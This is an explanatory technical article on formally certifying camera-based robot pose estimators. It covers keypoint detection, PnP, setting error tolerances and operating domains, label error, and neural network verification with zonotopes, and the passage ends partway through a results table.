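# Certifying robot pose estimators: what formal guarantees on perception error can and cannot provide

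## What a pose estimator does and what it means to certify one

An object's pose is its position and orientation in space. Three numbers give the position and three angles, usually roll, pitch and yaw, give the orientation, so roboticists often call it the 6D or 6DoF (six degrees of freedom) pose. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Object Pose Estimation* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also covers a simpler task that recovers only the rotation and a harder one that adds the object's size. A pose estimator is a program that computes a pose from sensor data, most often a camera image. The result may be the pose of an object relative to the camera, or of the camera relative to a landmark of known shape, such as a runway marking. The geometry is the same in both cases, because inverting an object's pose relative to the camera gives the camera's pose relative to the object.

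Certifying a pose estimator means establishing a limit on its error, by mathematical proof or by calibration on labelled data, and stating the conditions under which that limit holds.

Robots need poses to guide their actions. An arm must know a part's position and tilt to grip it, and a vehicle that docks itself must line up with the dock. An aircraft that lands by camera works out its own position from the runway markings, and Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) warn in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* that an undetected neural network error can distort the estimated approach path. Spacecraft rendezvous is harder still, because a dead satellite or piece of debris transmits nothing about its own state and the visiting craft must find the pose with its own sensors. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) explain in *Domain-Aware Conformal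 Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* that a single camera is appealing for this task because of its low mass, power draw and cost.

For these jobs, a planner needs the possible error as well as the estimated pose. *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone, 2026) gives the example of a traffic cone: a self-driving car should slow down if the cone's position is uncertain, but can drive on if the cone is clearly on the sidewalk. Most networks output a confidence score, but Chenni and colleagues argue that it is no substitute for knowing the possible error, because it is uncalibrated and can be most misleading on real images, where mistakes are most likely. *Provable and Control-Theoretic Methods for Deep Object Pose Estimation* (Avant, 2021) was an early attempt to replace such scores with provable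 bounds on both rotation and position.

### From image to pose

Some networks map an image directly to a pose. Others find particular points of the object in the image, and a geometric calculation then turns those points into a pose. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes this two-stage approach as more widespread and generally more accurate. *6D Pose Estimation via Keypoint Heatmap Regression with RGB-D Residual Neural Networks* (Almasi and Shafiei, 2026) presents a recent pipeline of this type.

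Before any image arrives, an engineer chooses keypoints on a 3D model of the object and records their 3D coordinates. Luo and colleagues use 23 keypoints on a parked airplane, and Chenni and colleagues use 11 on a satellite.

The network then takes the image and produces one heatmap per keypoint, a grid that gives each pixel a score for being that keypoint. Training penalises the network for the squared difference between its heatmap and a small bell-shaped blob placed over the keypoint's true location. In use, the software rescales the scores to add up to one and takes the highest-scoring pixel as the detected keypoint. Some versions instead average all the pixel positions, weighted by score. With the highest-pixel method, if a heatmap has two peaks of nearly equal height, a slight change in lighting that raises the lower one above the other will make the detected keypoint jump across the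 image.

The geometry that links keypoints to pose is the pinhole camera model, which treats the camera as a single point through which all light passes:

Zₖ · (uₖ, vₖ, 1)ᵀ = K (R Pₖ + t)

Here Pₖ is the 3D position of keypoint k in the object's own coordinates. The pose consists of a 3 × 3 rotation matrix R and a translation vector t, and R Pₖ + t is the keypoint's position in the camera's coordinates. Zₖ is the keypoint's depth, its distance in front of the camera along the viewing direction, and (uₖ, vₖ) is the pixel where it appears. K holds the camera's internal constants, which in the simplest case are the focal length f, measured in pixels, and the image centre. A point at sideways offset X and depth Z then appears f · X / Z pixels to the side of the image centre. OpenCV's *3D vision functionality*, the documentation for a widely used open-source vision library, starts from the same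 distortion-free model. Real lenses bend straight lines slightly, and engineers correct for that separately.

The division by depth makes some pixel errors change the estimated pose much more than others. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and two keypoints are a metre apart, both at a depth of 10 metres. They appear 100 pixels apart. If the network places both one pixel too far left, the estimated object moves sideways by one centimetre. If it instead places one of them a pixel too close to the other, the gap shrinks to 99 pixels and the estimated distance becomes 10.1 metres, an error of ten centimetres.

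The last step uses the formula in reverse to find R and t from the pixels and the 3D points. Fischler and Bolles (1981), in *Random Sample Consensus*, named this the perspective-n-point problem, or PnP, and asked how many points are needed to solve it. One or two points allow infinitely many camera positions, while three leave at most four that place the points in front of the camera. Practical systems use more than three points and look for the pose that minimises the reprojection error, the total squared distance between the detected keypoints and the pixels where the formula would put them.

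Least squares works well with small errors, which tend to cancel, but badly when a detector mistakes one feature for another, because such errors are large and do not average out. Fischler and Bolles proposed RANSAC to address this problem. It repeatedly draws a few points at random, computes the pose they imply, and counts how many other points agree with it, then keeps the pose with the most support. RANSAC is still widely used, but it is a heuristic, and Yang and Pavone (2023) note in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* that such heuristics often fail without notice.

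A small reprojection error is weak evidence of a correct pose. It shows only that the keypoints fit one another and the 3D model. If the network has shifted all the keypoints consistently, PnP will find a wrong pose that fits them closely.

### The general form of a certificate

Most certificates for pose estimators fit one template:

For every input that satisfies conditions A, the error of the estimated pose is at most ε.

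The statistical version concludes only that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − α. The miscoverage level α is the share of misses the user will accept, so with α = 0.1 the bound should hold at least nine times in ten. Santa Cruz and colleagues state their design goal in almost the same terms as the first version. They want an estimator whose error stays below a fixed bound at every camera pose in a region.

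Each part of the template can be weak while the statement as a whole remains true.

The conditions can be narrow. Those of Santa Cruz and colleagues are unusually explicit: the camera must be in a bounded region of poses from which the flat target is fully visible, poses that are far apart must not produce the same image, and the actual image may differ from an ideal one only within a set limit on pixel noise. Mud on the lens takes the robot outside these conditions, where the certificate is still true but no longer bounds the error. The robot cannot always tell that this has happened, because counting the corrupted pixels requires the ideal image at the true pose, and the true pose is what the robot is trying to find.

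The bound ε can be too large for the task. It can also be hard to interpret, because a pose combines metres and degrees, and a single number needs some rule for weighing one against the other. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a separate tolerance for each of the three rotation angles and three translation axes. These tolerances are easier to compare with the errors a gripper or landing gear can withstand.

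The word "every" in a guarantee may cover all poses in a region, or only altered versions of one photograph. Statistical guarantees usually drop it, because their probability is an average over all the images the robot might meet. Suppose nine images in ten are taken in daylight and one at dusk, and the bound holds for all the daylight images but none of the dusk ones. The average is still 90%, but a robot working at dusk has no protection. Combining several statistical guarantees weakens them further. Shaikewitz and colleagues consider ten keypoints, each with its own 90% region. If the misses are independent, all ten regions contain their keypoints about 35% of the time. If the misses may depend on one another in any way, the guaranteed figure is zero.

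### Four properties that share the word "certified"

Papers on pose estimation use "certified" and "certifiable" for at least four different properties. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a paper on verifying keypoint networks, groups several of them under one heading in its review of earlier work.

Luo and colleagues start from one image, define a set of altered versions of it (brighter, darker, with a vehicle parked nearby) and try to prove that the estimated pose stays within tolerance for all of them. This property, called local robustness, covers only that image and its altered versions.

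Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, work in the other direction, from a given image to the poses that could have produced it. They compute a set of poses that must contain the true one, as long as the target has the assumed shape and noise has corrupted no more than a fixed number of pixels.

Optimality certificates apply to the PnP step and similar geometric problems. *Certifiably Optimal Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (Yang and Carlone, 2021) defines a certifiable algorithm as one that runs in polynomial time and either returns the best possible fit with a proof that it is the best, or gives a measure of how far its answer may be from the best. The algorithm takes the keypoints as given, so, as Yang and Pavone point out, the optimal pose may be far from the correct one when the keypoints are unreliable.

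Yang and Pavone provide statistical coverage using a technique called conformal prediction. They measure a network's errors on labelled calibration images and use them to draw regions that contain the truth with a chosen probability, say 90%. The technique requires no assumption about how the network works, but new images must be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change their joint distribution.

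An estimator can have one of these four properties without the others. For example, a network might confuse the two ends of a satellite that look nearly alike, placing every keypoint on its counterpart at the far end. The estimated orientation is then wrong by 180 degrees. The network may make the same mistake at every brightness level, so its output is perfectly stable. Luo and colleagues' method would still catch the error because it measures deviation from the true keypoints of the starting image, but those keypoints must be known. The geometric solver can correctly prove that it has found the best fit to the misplaced points. A set of all poses consistent with the image would contain the right orientation, and probably the wrong one too unless some visible detail separates them. A coverage guarantee permits some misses, and this image may be one of them.

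### Soundness, completeness and bounds too loose to use

Soundness and completeness, two terms from software verification, describe how far to trust a method that issues certificates. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines them for verifiers, which are programs that try to prove a property of a neural network and return "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Neither is enough on its own, because a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "true", even for false properties, is complete.

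For safety, a false certificate is much worse than a failure to reach a verdict, and the yearly competition for neural network verification tools scores them accordingly. Under the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), a correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150 points.

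Sound methods usually give up completeness to save computing time. The reachable set, which is the exact set of outputs a network can produce from a set of images, has a very complicated shape, so the verifier encloses it in a simpler, larger shape and checks that instead. Suppose the tolerance is 5 centimetres and the network's true worst error is 4. If the simpler shape extends to 6, the verifier cannot confirm that the network is within tolerance, even though it is. The appendix of *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, calls this a "don't know" state. Exact solvers avoid it, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, and their running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

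Soundness also holds only for a mathematical model of the network. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network uses rounded arithmetic, in which the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, rounding downward, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. They prove that a verifier can be sound for a network in exact arithmetic but unsound for the same network running on a particular chip.

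A bound can be sound and still be too loose to be useful. Ladner and colleagues observe that returning the whole space of possible poses trivially solves their problem, because that set contains the true pose. They add a preference for smaller sets to rule this out. A method can also produce an uninformative bound unintentionally if it encloses the possible poses too loosely. No two orientations differ by more than 180 degrees, so a rotation bound of 180 degrees excludes nothing, and Yang and Pavone list such bounds among the limitations of their method. Whether a tighter bound is useful depends on the task. An error of at most 30 centimetres may be acceptable for a drone following a truck, but it is too large for a gripper that opens only two centimetres wider than the part it has to pick up.

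## Choosing the error tolerance and the conditions it must hold under

Before anyone can prove that a pose error stays below some ε, an engineer has to choose ε and the operating domain where the bound must hold. The operating domain is the set of poses, scenes, lighting and sensor conditions under which the robot will rely on the estimate. Both choices start from the task, but the camera also limits them because it measures some parts of a pose far better than others.

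### What a one-pixel error costs

Take a robot that docks at a flat, square panel 0.2 m wide, using a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels. When the panel faces the camera at distance z, its width in the image is

w = f · L / z

where f is the focal length and L the panel's true width. The panel spans 120 pixels at 1 m and 40 pixels at 3 m. To find the distance, the robot turns the formula round: z = f · L / w. If it measures 119 pixels when the true width is 120, the distance comes out as 1.008 m, about 8 mm too far. At 3 m, a reading of 39 pixels in place of 40 gives 3.077 m, an error of 77 mm from the same single pixel.

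Differentiating z with respect to w gives −fL/w², and putting fL/z in place of w turns this into a general rule:

distance error ≈ z² / (f · L) per pixel of error in width

Here f · L is 120, so the rule gives an error of 1/120 m (8 mm) at 1 m and 9/120 m (75 mm) at 3 m. Tripling the distance multiplies the error by nine. These figures assume that an edge is located to within one pixel. Software that uses the brightness of edge pixels can often locate it to within a fraction of a pixel, which reduces the error in proportion.

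Sideways errors are again much smaller than distance errors. A one-pixel shift of the whole panel moves the estimate sideways by z / f, which is 1.7 mm at 1 m and 5 mm at 3 m. The distance error is z / L times larger, which is 5 times at 1 m and 15 times at 3 m. *Error control in the set-up of stereo camera systems* (2015), on tracking animals in 3D, applies the same sideways rule at longer range. With a focal length of 3,000 pixels, a 3-pixel error on a target 100 m away gives a sideways error of 0.1 m. The paper also shows that an error in distance causes a sideways error of the same relative size. If the panel is 0.5 m off to one side at 3 m, a 75 mm error in distance moves the estimate sideways by another 12.5 mm.

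### Working back from the clearance

Suppose the robot's plug has 10 mm of play on each side of the socket, the robot steers to within 3 mm, and the engineers know the camera's position on the robot to within 2 mm. That leaves 5 mm for perception error. If the socket sits 10 cm below the panel's centre, a 1° roll error shifts the socket's estimated position sideways by 1.7 mm (0.1 m × sin 1°). A specification that allows 1° of roll error can therefore allow 3.3 mm of sideways error in the estimated position of the panel's centre. Adding the errors assumes that they are all in the same direction, which is the right assumption for a worst-case bound.

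An error of 3.3 mm corresponds to two pixels at 1 m but only two-thirds of a pixel at 3 m. At 3 m the robot does not need that accuracy yet, because it only has to head for the right part of the wall. The tolerance can reasonably grow with distance, with 3.3 mm required only over the last metre.

Braking sets a separate limit on distance error. A robot that starts to brake when the estimate reads 0.5 m, and needs 0.4 m to stop, can tolerate an estimate that is 100 mm too long. At that range, an error of one pixel changes the distance estimate by about 2 mm, so distance has the most room for error even though the camera measures it least accurately. Some tasks do not need distance. *Robust Vision Using Retro Reflective Markers for Remote Handling in ITER* (2020), on aligning tools for maintenance of a fusion reactor, measures position error only along the two axes parallel to the target and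 leaves out depth as irrelevant to the alignment.

### One number or several

Many benchmarks combine position and rotation error into one score. *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (2019) describes a contest that added the rotation error, in radians, to the position error divided by the true distance, so the same position error counted for more at close range. For the docking robot at 1 m, a score of 0.05 could mean a 50 mm position error with perfect orientation, or a 2.9° rotation error with perfect position. A certificate that kept the score below 0.05 would therefore allow up to 15 times the sideways error that the plug can tolerate.

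Combined scores can also hide which estimator suits a task. In *SPEED+*, Park, Märtens and colleagues (2021) tested several networks on photographs of a satellite mock-up under lamps that imitate sunlight reflected from the Earth. SPN had a position error of 0.45 m and an orientation error of 65°, while HigherHRNet had errors of 0.97 m and 35°. HigherHRNet had the better combined score (0.77 against 1.21, where lower is better), even though its position error was more than twice as large.

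Error tolerances can be set separately for each axis. Luo and colleagues allow 10° about each rotation axis, and five times as much error along one translation axis as along the other two. A bound on position can also vary by direction. At 3 m, a sphere large enough to cover a 75 mm distance error also allows 75 mm of sideways error, although the camera is accurate to 5 mm sideways. An ellipsoid that covers both errors has 1/225 of the sphere's volume. On real images, Shaikewitz and colleagues found that the uncertainty lay mostly along the camera's viewing direction, and their ellipsoids were several orders of magnitude smaller than fixed-shape bounds on position.

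Proofs about a keypoint network need the tolerance in pixels, because the network outputs pixel positions. For the panel, using the distance formula in reverse converts a 50 mm tolerance at 3 m into two-thirds of a pixel. With many keypoints, Luo and colleagues calculate how much each of the six pose numbers changes when each keypoint moves slightly, then look for the largest separate allowance for each keypoint that still keeps the pose within its limits. These allowances have to be small because even the worst combination of keypoint errors must keep the pose within its limits. A real pose error usually moves all the keypoints together, and when Luo and colleagues drew tolerable pose errors at random, only about 3 in 100,000 kept every keypoint inside its allowance. An estimator that fails this test may therefore still be accurate enough for the robot.

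### One image or a whole approach

Santa Cruz and colleagues certify each image independently, but their bound holds for every frame of an approach that stays within their conditions. They suggest that a filter could tighten the bound by intersecting each certified set of poses with the set that the robot's motion allows, but they leave that analysis to future work.

Statistical bounds weaken over many frames just as they do over many keypoints. An approach that lasts 20 seconds at 25 frames per second produces 500 images, so a bound that holds for 99% of images will fail on five of them on average. If the failures were independent, the chance of an approach with none would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1%. In practice, consecutive frames look alike, so failures tend to come in runs. Most approaches may then have none and a few may have many in a row, and a run of bad estimates is harder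 to filter out than a single one. To be 99% sure that the bound holds throughout an approach, however the failures depend on one another, the engineer needs a failure rate of at most 0.01/500 per image, or one in 50,000. Alternatively, the engineer can treat each approach as a single case and calibrate on its largest error, but this requires recording many complete approaches.

### Writing down the operating domain

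The conditions in the ITER paper are that the target is 300 to 500 mm away, less than 50 mm off centre horizontally and less than 100 mm vertically, rotated by less than 10°, and fully visible to both cameras. A fuller list for the docking robot might look like this.

| Condition | Entry for the docking robot |
|---|---|
| Pose range | Panel 0.3 to 3 m away, tilted by at most 20° |
| Visibility | All four corners at least 10 pixels inside the image |
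| Symmetry | Roll within 30° of upright |
| Lighting | Fewer than 1% of the panel's pixels saturated |
| Occlusion | Nothing in front of the panel |
| Camera calibration | Focal length 600 ± 3 pixels, optical centre known to 0.5 pixel |
| Object model | Panel width 200 ± 0.5 mm |

The last two rows matter because the robot computes distance from f and L as well as from the image. For small errors, the relative error in distance is at most the sum of the relative errors in f, L and w. The tolerances of 0.5% on focal length and 0.25% on panel width together allow a distance error of up to 7.5 mm at 1 m and about 22 mm at 3 m. These errors are the same in every frame, so averaging over frames does not reduce them.

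The optical centre, the pixel where the camera's axis meets the image, needs similar care. *Object Pose* reports that calibration yields fairly stable focal lengths, but the coordinates of the optical centre can vary by up to 10%. In an image 640 pixels wide, with the optical centre near pixel 320, that could be 32 pixels, which would shift the panel's estimated position sideways by 53 mm at 1 m. A poor calibration can also be hard to notice. *Pose estimation of a single circle using default intrinsic calibration* (2018) found that a wrong focal length gave a large reprojection error when the marker was close, but that farther away the error fell to about the level of the calibrated camera. Engineers should therefore check calibration at close range.

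Manufacturing tolerances limit how accurately the object model can match the physical object. The contractor who built the SPEED+ mock-up worked to a tolerance of ±0.0625 inch (1.6 mm) on features such as antennae and brackets. On a 0.2 m panel, an error of that size would be 0.8%, which corresponds to a 24 mm error in estimated distance at 3 m.

Lighting is the hardest condition to put into numbers. Park and colleagues discarded some of their lamp-lit photographs because the glare kept a person from judging even the approximate pose. This was reasonable for a benchmark, but error figures from the remaining images do not cover such glare, so an operating domain based on them has to exclude it. For occlusion, the pixel-noise limit of Santa Cruz and colleagues allows the wrong pixels to be scattered or clustered anywhere in the image, but a large object in front of the target exceeds it, as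 does a change in the overall lighting.

### Tolerances that no estimator can meet

Sometimes two different poses produce the same image. If the poses are a distance d apart, an estimator gives the same answer for both, and that answer must be at least d/2 from one of them. No estimator can therefore guarantee an error below d/2 from a single image. Santa Cruz and colleagues call a camera and target δ-identifiable over a region if any two poses in the region that give identical images are at most δ apart. The theorem that builds δ into an error bound is in "Computing every pose that could have produced the image".

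Symmetry is the clearest case. A plain square panel looks the same after a 90° turn, so without a limit on roll the worst rotation error is at least 45°. The table's limit of 30° either side of upright removes the ambiguity, as would a mark in one corner. Santa Cruz and colleagues tested several standard geometric solvers on a slow-vehicle sign, a triangle with clipped corners that looks the same after a 120° turn. The worst rotation errors of the PnP-based solvers ranged from 66° to 82°, which they attribute to the symmetry. Their own network had a worst error of 11.5° on the same test poses. It did not have to choose between symmetric orientations because its operating region excluded the alternatives.

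Two poses that are easy to tell apart up close can look alike from farther away. At 3 m, the docking panel looks about 39 pixels wide whether it is turned 10° to the left or 10° to the right. Perspective makes the nearer edge slightly taller, but each corner moves by only about a quarter of a pixel horizontally and vertically between the two views. If the software rounds corners to whole pixels, both views will often give the same reading, and the estimate must then be wrong by at least 10° for one of them. At 1 m the corners move by about two pixels, and the ambiguity disappears. The single-circle study also found that orientation error grew with distance.

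The details that break a symmetry can also become hard to see with distance. The outline of a set of runway markings is a rectangle, which looks the same after a half turn, and the digits and stripes inside show which way round it is. Santa Cruz and colleagues found that neighbouring markings merged in the image at greater distances, so software typically found 12 separate shapes instead of the 19 on the runway.

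They estimate δ by generating images for a grid of poses, grouping the images that match exactly, and taking the largest distance between poses in the same group. On a grid with steps of 50 mm and 5°, covering 1.6 million poses for the sign and 5.8 million for the runway, no two images matched, so the estimate was zero. The true δ cannot be zero, because an image has a finite number of pixels and poses that differ by a tiny amount produce the same image. The estimate misses such poses because it compares only those on the grid.

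### Errors in the labels

Checking an estimator on real images, or using them to calibrate an error bound, requires pose labels, which have errors of their own. The true error can be as large as the measured error plus the label error, so a bound computed against labels has to increase by the largest possible label error.

That error varies widely between datasets. *6-DoF Pose Estimation of Household Objects for Robotic Manipulation* (2022) measured it by photographing three scenes from two directions about 90° apart and labelling each view separately. Across 64 objects, surface points differed between the two labellings by 5.7 mm on average (median 4.3 mm). *HouseCat6D* (2022) combined the errors of its tracking system, annotation and camera calibration into an estimate of 1.35 to 1.73 mm. For *MR6D* (2025), a dataset for mobile robots that includes distant objects, the expected accuracy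 is in the low centimetres for static scenes and somewhat worse when things move.

The docking robot's 3.3 mm sideways tolerance is smaller than the household dataset's average label error of 5.7 mm, so testing against those labels could not show that even a perfect estimator meets the tolerance. The label error reported for HouseCat6D is small enough, but it is a root-mean-square value, a kind of average, and a guarantee requires a bound on the label error.

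Some widely used datasets have uneven labels. In YCB-Video, a set of videos of household objects, people set the poses by hand in the first frame of each video and software carried them through the rest (*PoseCNN*, 2017). *I Like to Move It* (2020) found that label quality was a common problem across several of its videos. Shaikewitz and colleagues warn that small errors in the pose labels of YCB-Video and another dataset, LM-O, become larger when converted to keypoint positions. With the docking camera, a 5.7 mm sideways label error at 1 m moves every keypoint by 3.4 pixels.

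The second satellite contest allowed for label error in its scoring. Park and colleagues explain that an estimate scores as perfect if its rotation error is under 0.169° and its position error is under 2.173 mm per metre of distance, which are the limits of the laboratory's calibration. At 10 m, the position threshold is almost 22 mm. They also calculate that a 0.1° misalignment of the camera would shift a label by 17.5 mm at that distance.

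Label errors can also make an estimator look better than it is. *IndustryShapes* (2026) labels some factory images by matching points in the image to a 3D model and solving PnP, the same calculation many estimators use. If both use the same wrong focal length, the label and the estimate will be wrong in the same direction, and the measured error will not include the part they share. An independent sensor can expose this, and *IndustryShapes* compares its labels with depth measurements for that purpose.

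## Proving that small image changes cannot move the estimate far

Once an engineer has set a tolerance, the most direct way to certify a keypoint network is neural network verification. The engineer defines a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and a verifier tries to prove that the network maps every input in the first set to an output in the second. The input set is hard to define for a pose estimator because nobody can write a formula for "every photograph of this aircraft in daylight". Researchers have instead started from a seed image, a single photograph with known keypoints, and tried to prove local robustness, meaning that the network's output stays acceptable for every image in a defined set of altered copies.

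### Describing a set of images

The simplest set lets every pixel change independently by up to a fixed amount. Luo and colleagues argue that this describes real disturbances badly, because a change in the weather or dust on the lens alters neighbouring pixels together. They use a convex hull, which contains every blend of the seed image and a few altered copies:

I = λ₀I₀ + λ₁I₁ + … + λₙIₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₀ + λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1

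I₀ is the seed image, and I₁ to Iₙ are the altered copies. Each pixel of the blend is the weighted average of the same pixel in all these images. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, if I₁ is 2 levels brighter than the seed image, an equal blend of the two is 1 level brighter. A hull built from one darker and one brighter copy therefore contains every uniform brightness shift between them, apart from small discrepancies where pixels reach 0 or 255.

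Suppose a fuel truck is pasted to the left of the aircraft in one copy of the image and to the right in another. An equal blend of the two contains two half-transparent trucks, and no blend contains one solid truck halfway between them. A certificate for this hull therefore covers the image with two half-transparent trucks but not one with a solid truck in the middle. For the same reason, a hull cannot represent a moving aircraft or a moving camera, and Luo and colleagues leave both to future work.

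### Pushing the set through the network

A keypoint network alternates two kinds of step. Linear steps, such as convolutions, compute weighted sums of nearby values. Between them comes a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A hull contains far too many images to run one by one, so the verifier tracks a shape that encloses all the values they can produce. A common choice is a zonotope:

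H = C + s₁G₁ + s₂G₂ + … + sₘGₘ, with every sₖ between −1 and 1

H is a full set of heatmaps and C is the centre of the zonotope. Each generator Gₖ lists how much every score changes when the slider sₖ moves from 0 to 1. Images can form a zonotope too. For brightness shifts of up to 2 levels, the centre is the seed image and the only generator has the value 2 at every pixel.

The verifier handles linear steps exactly by applying them to the centre and to each generator separately. A ReLU is also exact when its input has the same sign for every image in the set, because it leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. But if a value x can lie anywhere from −1 to 3, the output has a bend at zero that a zonotope cannot represent exactly. The verifier encloses the bend in a slanted strip, from 0.75x up to 0.75x + 0.75, and adds a new slider for the position within the strip.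 The strip always contains the true output, but it also contains values that no image produces. At x = 0 it runs from 0 to 0.75, while the ReLU gives exactly 0. This slack builds up from layer to layer. The verifier can reduce it by splitting the problem into smaller pieces and handling each one separately, but this takes more computing time.

At the end, the verifier checks whether any heatmap in the final zonotope has its highest pixel outside the allowed region. Suppose a heatmap has only two pixels, A at the true keypoint and B outside the allowed region. If A's score stays in [0.6, 0.9] and B's in [0.3, 0.5], A always scores higher, so the detected keypoint is always A and the verifier certifies it. If B's range is [0.3, 0.7] instead, A might score 0.6 while B scores 0.7, so the ranges alone do not support a certificate.

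The generators can sometimes settle such a case. Suppose A = 0.75 + 0.15s and B = 0.5 + 0.2s. These have the same overlapping ranges as before, but the same slider s moves both scores, and A − B = 0.25 − 0.05s never falls below 0.2, so A always wins. If B is instead 0.5 − 0.2s, then B wins at s = −1, by 0.7 to 0.6. This does not prove the network wrong, because those scores may lie in the slack and correspond to no image in the set, so the verdict is "unknown".

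### Runway keypoints that may not move at all

*Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) was an early application to pose estimation. It examines a prototype network that Boeing designed to help an aircraft land itself. The network has about 2 million parameters and finds 16 keypoints on the runway, including its four corners. The software first shrinks each photograph from 4000 × 3096 pixels to 112 × 112, so one pixel of the network's input covers about 36 × 28 original pixels.

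The requirement allowed no keypoint to move by even one pixel from where the network had placed it on the seed image. It compared the network's outputs only with each other, so a misplaced keypoint would pass as long as it moved less than a pixel. The verifier split each problem by treating undecided ReLUs as either on or off, and sent the cases it could not resolve to an optimisation solver. It had up to three hours for each problem.

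On 20 images, Kouvaros and colleagues proved robustness for all of them under brightness shifts of up to 0.00005, and for 16 under shifts of up to 0.05, with counterexamples for the other four. The larger shift is about 13 grey levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but far less than one level if they run from 0 to 255. Robustness to independent noise on every pixel, which involves 12,544 separate values on a 112 × 112 image instead of one, was much harder to prove. All 20 images passed with noise of up to 0.00000001, but none did at 0.001, where the verifier found counterexamples for eight and ran out of time on twelve. Even on a scale of 0 to 1, noise of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level.

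Many of the counterexamples looked identical to the original photographs. Noise confined to small patches around the keypoints did less harm, and every image withstood noise of 0.01 in patches of size 2.

### Turning a pose tolerance into keypoint allowances

A robot can tolerate some movement in its keypoints, so forbidding all of it rejects networks that are good enough. The separate keypoint allowances that Luo and colleagues use, described in the previous section, come from a formula for how PnP responds to small keypoint errors. PnP minimises the reprojection error E(p, v) over poses p for the detected keypoints v, so the slope of E with respect to p is zero at the solution. If the keypoints shift by a small δv, the pose must shift by a δp that brings the slope back to zero. To first order, that gives

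δp = J δv, where J = −(∂²E/∂p²)⁻¹ (∂²E/∂p∂v)

With 23 keypoints, J has 6 rows, one per pose number, and 46 columns, one per keypoint coordinate. Each limit on a pose number becomes a limit on a weighted sum of keypoint errors. To get the separate allowances, Luo and colleagues replace the entries of J with their absolute values, which covers the worst combination of errors.

The docking panel from the previous section shows how limiting each edge's error separately can be too strict. Suppose that at a distance of 1 m the robot can tolerate 3.3 mm of sideways error and 25 mm of distance error. The sideways limit corresponds to a shift of 2 pixels, so the errors of the left and right edges, added with their signs, must total no more than 4 pixels. The distance limit corresponds to a 3-pixel error in width, so the two errors must differ by no more than 3 pixels. If both edges have the same limit,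 it can be at most 1.5 pixels, because the edges might move in opposite directions. An error that moves both edges 2 pixels to the left exceeds that limit, even though the robot can tolerate it.

The formula for δp is only approximate, and Luo and colleagues tested it by sampling 5,000 sets of keypoint errors for each of 3,000 images, displacing every keypoint by its full allowance in a random direction. With tolerances of 10° on each rotation axis and 4, 4 and 20 m on the translation axes, about one sample in a thousand produced a pose outside the limits. Shrinking the allowances by a factor of 1.5 cut this to about seven in a million. It also cut the share of images the verifier could certify from 55% to 17% when two objects were pasted clear of the aircraft. The step from keypoints to pose has therefore been tested but not proved, even where the verifier has proved the step from image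 to keypoints.

The image-to-keypoint proof applies to a modified version of the network. Verification tools work best on classification, where one label must outscore all the others, so Luo and colleagues changed the end of the network to turn keypoint detection into classification. They divide each heatmap into patches about the size of the keypoint's allowance, average the scores in each patch, and check that the patch centred on the true keypoint has the highest average. The deployed network instead picks the highest-scoring pixel, which may be in another patch. For example, a patch with three pixels that each score 0.5 has a higher average than a patch with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, but the second patch contains the highest-scoring pixel.

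Luo and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if every heatmap has a single peak and is symmetric about it. The heatmaps from 3,000 seed images and 4,000 altered ones came close to meeting this condition. This is good evidence about typical heatmaps, but the proof requires the condition to hold for every image in the hull. A heatmap with two competing peaks, which can make a detected keypoint jump, violates it.

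The method scaled to a fairly large network, with 12 million parameters and 256 × 256 inputs. With tolerances 1.5 times as wide and 3 × 3 squares of random pixels as the disturbance, the verifier certified about 94% of cases. It took about five minutes per image when the squares were clear of the aircraft and 26 minutes when they covered keypoints.

### Checking all the keypoints together

In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu, two members of the same team, drop the separate allowances and keep the joint limits. Their program searches for a counterexample by looking for a solution that meets several conditions at once:

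- The sliders have values between −1 and 1, so the heatmaps lie in the zonotope.
- Each keypoint has a chosen pixel, and the errors of the chosen pixels together break at least one of the joint limits.
- Each chosen pixel scores at least as high as every pixel that the limits allow for that keypoint.

This is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with continuous variables (the sliders and scores) and whole-number variables (the choice of pixel). If the solver shows that no solution exists, the network is robust for the whole hull, because the zonotope contains every heatmap the network can produce from it. If a solution exists, the result is "unknown". The program works with the highest-scoring pixel directly, so it needs neither the patches nor the symmetry condition.

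With 23 heatmaps of 64 × 64 pixels, the program starts with 94,208 yes-or-no variables, one per pixel. It discards any pixel whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some allowed pixel, as in the first two-pixel example. On average, about 50 variables remain when the pasted objects are clear of the aircraft, and about 800 to 2,000 when they overlap it.

The experiment used 200 seed images of a parked aircraft, a network with about 657,000 parameters, and the same full tolerance of 10° and 4, 4 and 20 m. The altered copies had people or vehicles pasted in. Luo and Liu drew 100 random images from each hull and counted the seed images whose 100 samples all stayed within the limits. That count is an upper bound on the number any sound verifier could certify.

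| Pasted objects | Tolerance | Separate allowances | Joint check | No violation in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, clear of the aircraft | Full | 47.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| | Half | 0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| | One fifth | 0% | 71.6% | 100% |
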